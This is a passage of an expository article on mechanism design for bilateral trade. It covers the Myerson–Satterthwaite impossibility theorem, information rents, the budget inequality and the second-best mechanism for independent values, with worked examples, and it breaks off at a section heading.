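# The best achievable mechanism for trade between one buyer and one seller: why it is hard to characterise for independent values and why the characterisation fails for correlated ones

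## One seller, one buyer and what a trading mechanism must satisfy

In economic theory, bilateral trade is the problem of one seller who owns an item and one buyer who may want it, each of whom privately knows what the item is worth to them. If the buyer values it more than the seller does, some price in between would leave both better off. But the seller can get a better price by overstating the item's worth to them, and the buyer by understating it, so a worthwhile sale can fall through. Mechanism design, the part of economics that studies rules for people with private information, treats this as a problem of choosing rules for what the two may say to each other or to a mediator, and for when the item and the money then change hands. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in general no voluntary and self-financing set of rules makes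 every worthwhile sale happen. They also described the rules that come closest when the two values are independent, meaning that knowing one reveals nothing about the other.

### A sale with four cases

In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) works through an example small enough to check by hand. The item is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer, and all four combinations are equally likely. A sale is worthwhile unless the item is worth $80 to the seller and $20 to the buyer.

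Suppose a mediator collects both values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, recommends a sale at the midpoint. If a seller whose value is $0 expects the buyer to be honest, telling the truth brings a price of $10 or $50 with equal chances, an average of $30. Claiming $80 brings $90 half the time and no sale otherwise, an average of $45, so the seller lies. A buyer whose value is $100 has a similar reason to claim $20. If both lie, they do not trade, although they are the pair who would gain the most from trading.

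Myerson makes the lie less profitable by sometimes refusing a good sale. When both traders report the eager values ($0 and $100), they trade for certain at $50. When only one does, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the reluctant trader no profit: $20 if the buyer is the reluctant one, $80 if the seller is. A $0 seller now expects $33.33 whether they lie or tell the truth, so they gain nothing by lying. One time in twelve, the mediator blocks a sale that both traders would have welcomed, and Myerson shows that no plan that gives traders no reason to lie can block such sales less often.

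### Gains from trade and social welfare

The seller values the item at s and the buyer values it at b. Both traders know the joint distribution of (s, b), but neither knows the other's value. If the values are independent, the joint distribution is the product of two separate distributions, called the priors. A mechanism consists of an allocation rule x and two payment rules, p_B and p_S. When the traders report s and b, the item changes hands with probability x(s,b), the buyer pays p_B(s,b) and the seller receives p_S(s,b). The traders care about average profit and not about risk, so the buyer's payoff is b·x(s,b) − p_B(s,b), and the seller's, measured against keeping the item, is p_S(s,b) − s·x(s,b).

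There are two common ways to score a mechanism. The gains from trade are b − s when a sale happens and zero otherwise. Social welfare is the value of the item to whoever ends up with it, so b after a sale and s without one. For any allocation rule,

expected welfare = E[s] + E[(b − s)·x(s,b)],

that is, the seller's expected value at the outset plus the expected gains. No mechanism can change E[s], so whichever allocation rule maximises gains also maximises welfare.

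However, a mechanism can secure a large fraction of the possible welfare and none of the possible gains from trade. *Approximating Gains from Trade in Two-sided Markets via Simple Mechanisms* (Brustle, Cai and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a buyer who values the item at $5 and a seller who values it at $3. If they never trade, welfare is still $3 out of a possible $5, or 60 percent, but the gains are zero. In Myerson's sale, the seller's expected value E[s] is $40 and the largest possible gains average $35, so a mediator who did nothing would secure an average of $40 out of a possible $75, or 53 percent of the possible welfare.

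Let M be the seller's expected value and G the largest possible expected gains from trade, so that the largest possible expected welfare is M + G. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) state in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* that a mechanism secures a fraction β of this welfare exactly when its expected gains are at least βG − (1 − β)M. If G is small relative to M, this bound is negative, and the welfare guarantee does not ensure any gains. Conversely, a mechanism that secures a given fraction of the gains secures at least that fraction of welfare, as Blumrosen and Dobzinski (2016) point out in *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*.

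The difference shows up in the simplest mechanism, a fixed price set in advance, at which the two trade if both accept. Lin and colleagues prove that for independent values the best fixed price always achieves at least 0.738 of the possible welfare. But it guarantees no constant fraction of the gains, because the guarantee falls from 54 percent when G equals M to 26 percent when G is a hundredth of M, and approaches zero as G shrinks further relative to M.

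### Why honest reports are enough

In a direct mechanism, each trader simply reports a value. The revelation principle states that for any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, some direct mechanism has an equilibrium in which both traders report honestly and the outcomes are the same. Theorists can therefore confine themselves to direct mechanisms in which honesty is an equilibrium, even though real bargaining seldom looks like this and traders haggle, bluff, make final offers and walk out.

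The proof starts with any procedure and an equilibrium of it, meaning a strategy for each trader that is best for them given the other's strategy. A mediator asks each trader for their true value, works out what a trader with that value would have done in the procedure, and carries out the result. A trader who could gain by giving the mediator a false value could also have gained in the original procedure by behaving as someone with that value would, but no such gain exists in an equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces the first version of this result to Allan Gibbard in 1973; several economists independently extended it later in the decade.

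Myerson's sale illustrates the principle for a procedure in which traders lie. Under the midpoint plan, one equilibrium has the seller always claim $80 while the buyer is honest. They then trade at $90 whenever the buyer's value is $100, and a mediator could produce the same outcome without any lying by posting a price of $90. In another equilibrium, each eager trader lies with probability 0.6. The gains average $30 in the first equilibrium and $20 in the second, compared with $33.33 under the honest plan that deliberately refuses some trades. Because an honest mechanism can reproduce any equilibrium, a limit on what honest mechanisms can achieve also applies to every form of haggling.

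The revelation principle puts a ceiling on what the best equilibrium can achieve, but it does not guarantee that traders will reach a good one. In the double auction, both traders name a price and, if the buyer's is higher, trade at a price between the two. According to the Academy's survey, this auction has uncountably many equilibria, with welfare ranging from the best attainable to zero.

### Honesty, participation and the budget

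A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if telling the truth maximises each trader's expected payoff when the other tells the truth. For the seller this means that, for every true value s and every false report s′,

E[p_S(s,b) − s·x(s,b) | s] ≥ E[p_S(s′,b) − s·x(s′,b) | s],

and the buyer's condition is the same with the roles exchanged. The bar matters. The seller averages over the buyer's possible values *given* their own. If the values are independent, the condition after the bar is idle, because a $0 seller and an $80 seller hold the same beliefs about the buyer. With correlated values a trader's own value is evidence about the other's, which is why Dobzinski and Shaulker (2023), in *Bilateral Trade with Correlated Values*, write the definition with conditional distributions.

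Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility is stricter because it requires honesty to be each trader's best choice whatever the other reports. Myerson's plan satisfies the Bayesian condition but not this one. A seller with a value of $0 who knew the buyer had reported $100 would get $50 by being honest and 5/6 of $80, about $67, by claiming $80, so the plan works only if the mediator keeps the reports confidential.

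The participation requirement also varies in strength. Under interim individual rationality, a trader who knows their own value but not the other's expects not to lose by taking part. Under ex post individual rationality, no trader loses in any realised outcome, so any sale takes place at a price between s and b, and nobody pays if there is no sale. A weaker requirement than either is that a trader expect no loss before learning their own value. Myerson and Satterthwaite recall that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found mechanisms that meet this requirement and realise every worthwhile sale without a subsidy. Under these mechanisms, however, some traders would rather not take part once they know their value.

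Exact budget balance requires that the seller always receive exactly what the buyer pays, so p_B(s,b) = p_S(s,b) for every s and b. Weak budget balance requires only that the mechanism need no subsidy in expectation. When values are independent and participation constraints are interim, the choice between them does not affect what is achievable. Börgers and Norman (2005), in *A Note on Budget Balance under Interim Participation Constraints*, give a simple proof of this equivalence, and Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, establish it for bilateral trade with arbitrary independent priors.

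One way to see it is to start from a weakly balanced mechanism and hand any expected surplus to the seller as a lump sum, so that average payments and average receipts both equal some amount m. Let P_B(b) be what a buyer with value b pays on average and P_S(s) what a seller with value s receives on average. Then replace both payments by the single transfer

P_B(b) + P_S(s) − m

from buyer to seller. Averaged over s it equals P_B(b), and averaged over b it equals P_S(s), so neither trader's expected payoff from any report has moved, and the budget now balances to the cent. Independence does real work here, since the averages must not depend on who is doing the averaging. The transfer is also an odd one, because the buyer may owe it when no sale takes place. Myerson and Satterthwaite use a payment of this form in their own proof and remark on exactly that feature. A payment without a sale is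 a side payment, and ex post individual rationality as defined above forbids it.

The two papers on which most of the later argument turns make different choices:

| | Myerson and Satterthwaite | Dobzinski and Shaulker |
|---|---|---|
| Values | independent | any joint distribution |
| Honesty | Bayesian | Bayesian, with stricter versions studied alongside |
| Participation | interim | ex post |
| Budget | exact | exact |
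| Side payments | allowed | ruled out |
| Allocation | lotteries allowed | sale or no sale |

When values are independent, requiring ex post rather than only interim participation usually loses no further gains from trade. *Ex ante efficient, ex post individually rational trade* derives weak conditions under which suitable payments achieve this. When values are correlated, the availability of side payments matters a great deal, and Dobzinski and Shaulker caution that their upper bounds apply only to deterministic, ex post individually rational mechanisms.

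If a mechanism must satisfy the strict version of every requirement, its designer has little choice left. Dobzinski and Shaulker (2026), in *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, repeat a well-known argument that applies to mechanisms without lotteries. For any given buyer's report, the price must be the same for every seller's report that leads to a sale, because otherwise the seller would choose the report with the highest price. By the same reasoning, the price cannot vary with the buyer's report. Since the buyer pays what the seller receives, there is a single fixed price that depends on neither report.

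### First best, second best and what it means to characterise them

The first best is the expected gains if trade happens exactly when b exceeds s, or E[max(b − s, 0)]. In Myerson's sale it is $35. The second best is the largest expected gains (strictly, the supremum) that any mechanism can reach under Bayesian incentive compatibility, interim individual rationality and weak budget balance. In Myerson's sale it is $33.33, about 95 percent of the first best. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* shows that the second best is strictly below the first best (SB < FB in the notation of *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2021)) whenever the two values are independent, their ranges overlap and each has positive density throughout its range. The maximum may be lower if individual rationality must hold ex post.

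To "characterise" the second best can mean to give a formula, a structural description or a procedure. If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, for example, Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula is that trade should happen when b exceeds s by at least 1/4. A structural description gives the form of the best allocation rule for a whole class of priors but leaves some quantity to solve for in each case. Most of their 1983 result is of this kind. A procedure takes the distributions as input and returns the best mechanism. For the four-case sale, Myerson writes down eight unknowns, a probability of trade and a price for each case, and notes that after a change of variables the best mechanism can be found by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. Liu and colleagues do the equivalent for independent priors on any finite grid of values.

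In practice, a mechanism can be characterised in one of these senses but not another. Blumrosen and Dobzinski complain that the second best is "not given as a closed-form formula" and can be hard to describe even for simple distributions. Brustle and colleagues call its allocation and price rules extremely complex and doubt that they could be used in practice. Both complaints are consistent with the structure being understood and with a computer being able to find the numbers.

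Dobzinski and Shaulker's 2023 paper looks for upper limits on what any mechanism can secure when the values are correlated. Blumrosen and Mizrahi had obtained such a limit for independent values from Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 characterisation. Dobzinski and Shaulker did not follow that route because, they write, the characterisation is "often hard to compute for independent distributions" and "does not apply to joint distributions" (meaning correlated ones, since independent values also have a joint distribution). The first claim could mean that a formula is hard to find or that the computation is hard, and it is much easier to defend in the first sense. The second could mean that a step in the 1983 derivation fails or, much more strongly, that correlated values admit no comparable description at all. Only the weaker reading follows from Myerson and Satterthwaite's assumption of independence.

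## Why no mechanism secures every worthwhile trade

In Myerson's four-case sale, a mediator who insists on all three worthwhile sales runs short of money whatever prices they choose. A seller who values the item at $80 then sells half the time (whenever the buyer's value is $100) and must receive at least $80 per sale on average to break even. A $0 seller could claim to value the item at $80, collect the same money and give up an item worth nothing to them, so they stay honest only if they expect at least half of $80, or $40, from honesty. A $100 buyer, who could claim a value of $20, must also expect a gain of at least $40. The $0 seller and the $100 buyer each turn up half the time, so the two traders together must expect at least $40 on average, but the sales generate an average gain of only $35.

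Myerson's plan blocks some of the reluctant traders' sales, which lowers the amount needed to $33.33, exactly what the remaining sales generate. Economists call the payoff that keeps a trader honest an information rent. Theorem 1 of Myerson and Satterthwaite extends the same calculation to values that can fall anywhere in an interval, and reduces it to a single inequality.

### From honest reports to information rents

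Let the seller's value lie between s_min and s_max, with a density f_S that is continuous and positive throughout. F_S(s) is the probability that the seller's value is at most s. The buyer's value lies between b_min and b_max, with density f_B and cumulative probability F_B. Take any mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium. A seller who reports r sells with some probability x_S(r) and receives some amount P_S(r), both averaged over the buyer's possible values. If their true value is s, they expect

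P_S(r) − s·x_S(r).

This expression already relies on independence. Sellers with different true values hold the same beliefs about the buyer, so reporting r gives each of them the same average payment and the same chance of a sale. Their true value affects only how much they lose by giving up the item. If the values were correlated, x_S and P_S would depend on the true value as well as on the report.

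Write U_S(s) = P_S(s) − s·x_S(s) for the payoff from honesty, and compare two sellers with values s < r. Neither may gain by imitating the other, so

U_S(s) ≥ P_S(r) − s·x_S(r) = U_S(r) + (r − s)·x_S(r),

U_S(r) ≥ P_S(s) − r·x_S(s) = U_S(s) − (r − s)·x_S(s).

Together these give

(r − s)·x_S(s) ≥ U_S(s) − U_S(r) ≥ (r − s)·x_S(r).

Comparing the two ends shows that x_S(s) ≥ x_S(r). A seller with a lower value must therefore sell at least as often as one with a higher value. Now divide by r − s and let r approach s. Wherever x_S has no jump, both ends converge to x_S(s), so the seller's payoff falls at the rate x_S(s) as their value rises. Since a function that never rises can have only countably many jumps, adding up the slopes gives

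U_S(s) = U_S(s_max) + ∫ x_S(t) dt, for t from s to s_max.

For the buyer everything runs in the opposite direction. The probability x_B(b) of getting the item never falls as b rises, and

U_B(b) = U_B(b_min) + ∫ x_B(t) dt, for t from b_min to b.

The integrals are the information rents, and they contain no payments. A seller's rent depends only on how often sellers with *higher* values trade, because those are the types they could imitate. Two mechanisms with the same allocation rule can therefore give traders different expected payoffs only through the constants U_S(s_max) and U_B(b_min), the payoffs of the highest-value seller and the lowest-value buyer. This is a form of the revenue equivalence theorem. It fails when values are correlated, because a change in a trader's value then also changes their beliefs about the other trader's value, which affects their expected payoff.

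### The budget inequality

What do the rents cost on average? If a seller with value t trades more often, the rent of every seller with a value below t goes up, and a fraction F_S(t) of sellers are below. The seller's expected rent is therefore ∫ F_S(t)·x_S(t) dt over the seller's range. The buyer's is ∫ (1 − F_B(t))·x_B(t) dt over the buyer's range, because buyers with values above t are the ones who could imitate a buyer with value t. (Lecture notes from Ohio State University spell out the step, which is a reversal of the order of integration.) Dividing by the densities turns the sum of the two into a charge on each sale:

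expected rents = E[(F_S(s)/f_S(s) + (1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b))·x(s,b)].

If the budget balances exactly, no money enters or leaves, and the two traders' payoffs add up to the gains from trade, E[(b − s)·x(s,b)]. They also add up to the rents plus the two constants. Hence

U_S(s_max) + U_B(b_min) = E[((b − (1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b)) − (s + F_S(s)/f_S(s)))·x(s,b)].

We write Λ(x) for the right-hand side. Interim individual rationality requires both terms on the left to be at least zero, so every feasible mechanism satisfies the budget inequality Λ(x) ≥ 0.

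The term b − (1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b) is the buyer's virtual value, and s + F_S(s)/f_S(s) is the seller's. Each is the true value adjusted for the rent created by trading with that type. If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the virtual values are 2b − 1 and 2s. A sale between a seller at 0.2 and a buyer at 0.6 produces gains of 0.4 but adds 0.2 to the seller's rents and 0.4 to the buyer's, so it reduces the budget by 0.2. A sale between a seller at 0.1 and a buyer at 0.9 produces gains of 0.8 and rents of 0.2, and the remaining 0.6 can help pay for other sales.

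The converse also holds. Take any allocation rule for which x_S never rises, x_B never falls and Λ(x) ≥ 0. Let the seller receive P_S(s) = s·x_S(s) + ∫ x_S(t) dt, with t from s to s_max, and let the buyer pay P_B(b) = b·x_B(b) − ∫ x_B(t) dt, with t from b_min to b. A buyer with value b who reports r instead loses

∫ (x_B(t) − x_B(r)) dt, for t from r to b,

which is never negative because x_B never falls. The same reasoning applies to the seller. On average the buyer pays Λ(x) more than the seller receives. The designer can hand this surplus to either trader and then merge the two payments into a single transfer, as in the previous section, a step that relies on independence a second time.

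So the allocation rule alone decides whether suitable payments exist. A designer who wants to know whether some pattern of trade is feasible needs to check that the two averages x_S and x_B move in the right direction and that one number is not negative. For uniform values the number is

Λ(x) = 2·E[(b − s − 1/2)·x(s,b)],

so among the pairs who trade, the buyer's value must exceed the seller's by at least 1/2 on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite stress that this holds whatever the rules of the bargaining, provided that the traders play an equilibrium and that either can stay out if they expect to lose.

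### Inserting the efficient rule

Suppose trade happens exactly when b exceeds s. A seller with value s sells with probability 1 − F_B(s), which never rises with s, and a buyer with value b buys with probability F_S(b), which never falls with b. This efficient rule therefore satisfies both monotonicity conditions, so whether it can be implemented depends only on Λ. With uniform values, the rule fails the condition on Λ because the average of b − s among pairs with b > s is only 1/3.

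For general priors, Myerson and Satterthwaite put the rule into Λ and integrate. A quicker route starts from a formula that McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, derives for the first best. When b exceeds s, the gain b − s is the length of the stretch between them. Its expected length is the sum, over every number t, of the probability that t lies between s and b. Since the values are independent, this probability is F_S(t)·(1 − F_B(t)), and

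first best = ∫ (1 − F_B(t))·F_S(t) dt, over all t.

The integrand is also the probability that a fixed price of t would lead to a sale.

Under the efficient rule x_S(t) = 1 − F_B(t), so the seller's expected rent is the integral of this same expression over the seller's range. Since x_B(t) = F_S(t), the buyer's expected rent is its integral over the buyer's range. If the two ranges overlap, they jointly cover every t that contributes to the gains, and both include the overlap. The rents therefore exceed the gains by

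∫ (1 − F_B(t))·F_S(t) dt, for t from b_min to s_max.

Any part of this stretch outside the overlap contributes nothing. The shortfall is positive whenever the ranges overlap in more than a point, so no voluntary, self-financing mechanism can then make every worthwhile trade happen. Vickrey had already shown that no mechanism can be efficient, make honesty a dominant strategy and run without a subsidy. Relaxing the honesty requirement to a Bayesian one still does not make efficiency possible without a subsidy if traders who know their own value may refuse to take part.

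The shortfall is also the smallest outside subsidy that would make the efficient rule feasible. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that this minimum stays the same if a broker pays amounts that vary with the reports instead of a lump sum.

For values uniform on [0,1], the subsidy is ∫ (1 − t)·t dt = 1/6, which equals the first-best gain. The two are equal whenever both values have the same range, because each trader's rent then equals the entire gain. The two rents add up to twice the gain, and the subsidy covers the difference.

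In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each trader's price depends only on the other's report. When b exceeds s, the buyer pays s and the seller receives b. Neither can improve their price by lying, so honesty is a dominant strategy, and each trader gains the full b − s. *When Walras meets Vickrey* (Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti, 2022) points out that an outsider must therefore add b − s to every efficient trade. By revenue equivalence, no other efficient mechanism needs a smaller subsidy on average.

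If the ranges differ, the designer can make the VCG mechanism less generous and still keep both traders willing to take part. The buyer pays s or b_min, whichever is larger, and the seller receives b or s_max, whichever is smaller. In general, efficient trade is possible if and only if the VCG mechanism with the smallest transfers that keep everyone willing to take part needs no subsidy in expectation. Figueroa and Skreta (2026) use this test in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* and credit it to Krishna and Perry and to Makowski and Mezzetti.

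### When the ranges do not overlap, and other ways out

Suppose the seller's value lies between 0 and 1 and the buyer's between 2 and 3. A sale is always worthwhile, and a fixed price of 1.5 secures it without either trader reporting a value. In the integrals, numbers between 1 and 2 add to the gains but to neither trader's rent. The cheapest VCG mechanism charges the buyer 2 and pays the seller 1, which leaves a surplus of 1. If the seller's whole range lies above the buyer's, the efficient rule is never to trade, which requires no payments. The impossibility therefore applies only when the traders do not know in advance whether a sale is worthwhile.

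It also depends on who owns the item at the outset. The Ohio State University notes take uniform values on [0,1] and give each trader half of the item. Both report a value, and whoever reports the higher one buys the other's half for a third of their own report. A trader with value v who reports r then expects

1/6 − r²/2 + r·v,

which is largest at r = v. Honesty brings 1/6 + v²/2, and this exceeds v/2, the value of keeping one's half, by at least 1/24 for every v. The item always ends up with the trader who values it more, and nobody pays a subsidy. It works because a trader does not know when reporting whether they will buy or sell, so the temptation to overstate as a seller offsets the temptation to understate as a buyer. The Coase theorem holds that property rights do not affect efficiency, but with private information they do. In Figueroa and Skreta's model with two different items,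 a single owner of both can trade efficiently in some cases where the items are substitutes, but never where they are complements.

A further assumption, which *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2015) drops, is that traders care only about average profit. In the paper's opening example, a trader of type v with money m has utility m without the item and (1 + v)·m with it, so the item is worth more to a trader with more money. Suppose each trader starts with $100 and a coin toss decides who gets the item and all $200. A seller of type c then has expected utility ½·(1 + c)·200, the same as from staying out. A buyer of type v has expected utility (1 + v)·100, compared with 100 from staying out. Neither trader reports a type, so lying is impossible, and no other arrangement would make both better off.

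This sense of efficiency is weaker than the one in the 1983 theorem, since the coin may give the item to the trader with the lower type. Garratt and Pycia's general result also requires that private information not affect the traders' preferences too much, and they note that there is less scope for efficient trade as preferences approach the standard case. The impossibility still holds for traders who care only about average profit.

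### Gaps in the priors

Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample to show that their proof needs positive density throughout both ranges. The seller's value is 1 or 4, the buyer's is 0 or 3, and each possibility has probability one half. The ranges overlap, yet a fixed price of 2 is fully efficient, since the only worthwhile sale is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3, and both accept that price. A seller with value 1 could only pretend to have value 4, and a seller with value 4 never sells, so the mechanism need not pay the seller to be honest. Myerson's sale also has just two types on each side, but the reluctant types trade half the time under the efficient rule, so having only a few possible values is not enough to escape the impossibility.

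*How Pervasive Is the Myerson-Satterthwaite Impossibility?* reports a computer search over such discrete cases. The impossibility appeared to hold generally when there were many possible values, but it failed to hold "with surprising frequency" in settings with a realistic structure.

Myerson and Satterthwaite add that full efficiency becomes impossible in their example if any positive density, however small, is spread over the whole of both intervals. Suppose each trader's value has a 1 percent chance of being drawn instead from a uniform distribution over their interval. The fixed price of 2 still secures 99.7 percent of the first-best gains, but the subsidy that full efficiency requires rises from zero to 0.497, which is as much as all the gains together. The subsidy needed to secure the last worthwhile trades can therefore be very large even when the best unsubsidised mechanism loses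 almost nothing.

The counterexample also shows why the budget inequality needs a more general form. The ratios F_S/f_S and (1 − F_B)/f_B have no meaning where a density is zero or where a single value has positive probability. Flesch, Schröder and Vermeulen, in *The bilateral trade model in a discrete setting*, derived an analogue for finitely many values. Liu and colleagues cover arbitrary independent priors by leaving the rents as integrals and never dividing by a density. For values between 0 and 1,

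Λ(x) = E[b·x_B(b) − ∫ x_B(t) dt] − E[s·x_S(s) + ∫ x_S(t) dt],

where t runs from 0 to b in the buyer's integral and from s to 1 in the seller's. The first bracket is the most that a buyer with value b will pay on average, and the second is the least that a seller with value s will accept. Λ(x) is thus the largest expected surplus that any honest and voluntary mechanism with allocation rule x can collect. As before, a rule is feasible if and only if x_S never rises, x_B never falls and Λ(x) ≥ 0.

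The formula involves trade probabilities at every t, including values that never occur, and this resolves the puzzle of the two-point example. Values in that example run up to 4, so the seller's integral does too. Suppose the rule prescribes trade whenever b exceeds s, even for impossible values such as a seller at 2. Then Λ is −1/2, and the rule looks infeasible. But the designer can treat every seller above 1 like a seller at 4, and every buyer below 3 like a buyer at 0. No actual trade changes, the rents vanish, and Λ rises to +1/2. Liu and colleagues use this rounding, sellers up and buyers down, to turn the general formula into one for any finite grid of values. With positive density everywhere, the designer cannot round values without giving up real trades.

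Λ(x) is an upper bound on the expected budget surplus, so even a mechanism that is only weakly budget balanced needs Λ(x) ≥ 0. Weak and exact budget balance therefore give the same second best for arbitrary independent priors. This second best is the largest value of E[(b − s)·x(s,b)] over all rules x that satisfy the two monotonicity conditions and Λ(x) ≥ 0.

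## The best mechanism for well-behaved independent distributions

The probability of 5/6 in Myerson's four-case sale follows from requiring the gains from trade to cover the traders' rents. A sale between a $0 seller and a $100 buyer produces a gain of $100 and adds no rent, because no other type would profit from imitating either of them. A sale with one reluctant trader produces a gain of only $20 and adds $80 of rent for the eager type on the same side, leaving a $60 shortfall, or 33 cents of gains per dollar of shortfall. All cases are equally likely, so the $100 surplus from the sale between eager traders covers the shortfall from 100/60 sales with a reluctant trader. Since there are two such cases, each can go ahead with probability 5/6.

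When values can fall anywhere in an interval, some sales produce a larger gain per dollar of budget than others. The designer should approve the sales with the largest gain per dollar first and continue until the budget runs out. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, explains Theorem 2 of Myerson and Satterthwaite in similar terms.

### The Lagrangian

Let R(s,b) be the rents that a sale between a seller at s and a buyer at b adds:

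R(s,b) = F_S(s)/f_S(s) + (1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b).

The budget surplus is then Λ(x) = E[(b − s − R(s,b))·x(s,b)]. To maximise the gains subject to Λ(x) ≥ 0, leave the two monotonicity conditions aside for a moment and put a price λ ≥ 0 on the budget. Adding λ·Λ(x) to the gains gives the Lagrangian

(1 + λ)·E[(b − s − α·R(s,b))·x(s,b)], where α = λ/(1 + λ).

Whether one pair trades has no effect on what another pair contributes to this expectation, so the designer can maximise it pair by pair. A pair should trade exactly when b − s exceeds α·R(s,b), or

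s + α·F_S(s)/f_S(s) < b − α·(1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b).

By Theorem 2, if this rule, x^α, satisfies the monotonicity conditions and balances the budget exactly for some α between 0 and 1, then no feasible mechanism produces larger expected gains. The proof has three steps. Any feasible rule x has Λ(x) ≥ 0, so its gains are at most its Lagrangian. The rule x^α maximises the Lagrangian, so the Lagrangian of x is at most that of x^α. Since Λ(x^α) = 0, the Lagrangian of x^α equals its gains.

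The condition b − s > α·R is the same as b − s > λ·(R − (b − s)). A sale that drains the budget therefore goes ahead only if its gain is at least λ times the drain, where λ is the gain that the last dollar of budget buys. In the four-case sale, λ is 1/3 and α is 1/4. The two kinds of reluctant sale there yield the same gain per dollar drained, and the budget covers only part of them, so Myerson needs a lottery. With the well-behaved densities of Theorem 2, such ties have probability zero, and each pair either trades for certain or does not trade.

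### From efficient trade to a broker's profit

At α = 0 the rents have no weight, so x^α is the efficient rule. At α = 1, trade happens when the buyer's virtual value exceeds the seller's. Only sales that add to the budget then take place, so this rule maximises the budget surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that if the two traders could trade only through a broker, the broker would choose this rule to maximise profit.

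A seller who posts a price p expects a profit of (1 − F_B(p))·(p − s). Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best price is where the buyer's virtual value equals s. Loertscher and Marx (2024), in *Bargaining among partners*, therefore interpret the buyer's virtual value as marginal revenue and the seller's as marginal cost. A broker equates the two, like a firm with market power over both its customers and its suppliers.

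For α between 0 and 1, each side of the rule is a weighted average of the true value and the virtual value, with weight α on the virtual value. Loertscher and Marx (whose α is 1 − α here) compare these averages to Ramsey pricing, under which a regulated firm marks up its prices like a monopolist, but only enough to cover its costs. In bilateral trade, the costs are the information rents. A mechanism that maximises gains from trade therefore restricts trade for the same reason as a profit-seeking broker, to reduce these rents, but only enough to balance the budget.

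### Why a suitable α exists

A prior is regular if its virtual values rise with the true value. Myerson and Satterthwaite say that a very wide class of distributions satisfies this assumption. If both priors are regular and their ranges overlap, some α balances the budget.

Under regularity, the weighted averages of true and virtual values rise with the true value for every α from 0 to 1. A seller with a lower value therefore trades at least as often as one with a higher value, and the reverse holds for buyers. This satisfies the monotonicity conditions, so the designer can choose α by considering only the budget constraint.

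The surplus Λ(x^α) is negative at α = 0, by the impossibility theorem. As α rises, each sale that drops out has a gain smaller than α·R, and hence smaller than R, so removing it increases the surplus. At α = 1 no remaining sale lowers the surplus, so it cannot be negative. The surplus also never jumps, because a whole block of sales cannot drop out at once: for any given buyer value and any α below 1, at most one seller value makes the two sides of the rule equal, and this value shifts smoothly with α. The surplus must therefore equal zero at some α in (0, 1].

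If the ranges do not overlap, the efficient rule needs no subsidy and α is 0. If a prior is not regular, the α that balances the budget may give a rule that violates monotonicity, and the designer then has to iron the virtual values.

### Both values uniform between 0 and 1

With uniform priors, R(s,b) = s + 1 − b, so the rents of a sale are 1 minus the gap between the two values. A pair trades when b − s exceeds α·(1 − (b − s)), and the whole rule reduces to a minimum gap

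k = α/(1 + α).

The gap b − s takes each value d between 0 and 1 with density 1 − d. The expected gains are therefore the integral of d·(1 − d) from k to 1, and the surplus is the integral of (2d − 1)·(1 − d) over the same range:

gains = 1/6 − k²/2 + k³/3,

Λ = (1 − k)²·(4k − 1)/6.

The budget balances only at k = 1/4 and at k = 1, where nobody trades. Taking k = 1/4 gives α = 1/3 and λ = 1/2.

| Rule | α | Minimum gap | Probability of trade | Expected gains | Share of first best | Budget surplus |
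|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% | −1/6 |
| Second best | 1/3 | 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 | 84.4% | 0 |
| Broker | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 50% | 1/24 |

The second best blocks 7/16 of worthwhile sales but loses only 5/32 of the gains, because the blocked sales are those with the smallest gaps between the buyer's and seller's values. A fixed price of 1/2 achieves gains of 1/8, or 75 percent of the first best.

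The multiplier λ measures the return on a small subsidy. Since λ is 1/2, the first small subsidy adds about 50 cents of gains per dollar. The return then falls as the designer moves on to less valuable sales. The full subsidy of 1/6 that efficient trade requires adds only 5/192 to the gains, or 16 cents per dollar, and the rest of the subsidy goes to the traders as rents.

The payments can be arranged in more than one way. Myerson and Satterthwaite's broker charges the buyer the lowest value they could have reported and still bought the item, and pays the seller the highest value they could have reported and still sold it. Under the second-best rule, the buyer pays s + 1/4 and the seller receives b − 1/4. As in the VCG mechanism, honesty is a dominant strategy. The broker earns money on sales with a gap below 1/2 and loses money on those with a larger gap. The gap averages 1/2 among the pairs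 who trade, so the broker breaks even in expectation.

To balance the budget in every sale, the buyer can instead pay the seller a single price of

(s + b + 1/2)/3.

Honest reporting is then optimal only on average over the other trader's values. But this price lies between s and b whenever the gap is at least 1/4, and no money changes hands without a sale. So with uniform priors, requiring individual rationality ex post rather than interim does not reduce the best achievable expected gains from trade.

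The limit of 84.4 percent also assumes that both traders know their own value precisely. In *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*, Schottmüller (2023) considers a buyer who learns only whether b is above 1/3 and a seller who learns only whether s is below 2/3. A buyer who learns that b is above 1/3 values the item at 2/3 on average, and a seller who learns that s is below 2/3 values it at 1/3, so both accept a price of 1/2. They trade with probability 4/9 and gain 1/3 on average when they do, so the expected gain is 4/27, which is 88.9 percent of the first best. A few of these sales are mistakes (a seller at 0.6 may sell to a buyer at 0.4), but traders who know less can collect less rent. With up to four possible signals for each trader, chosen optimally, the expected gain reaches 97.5 percent of the first best in Schottmüller's numerical calculations.

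### Splitting the difference

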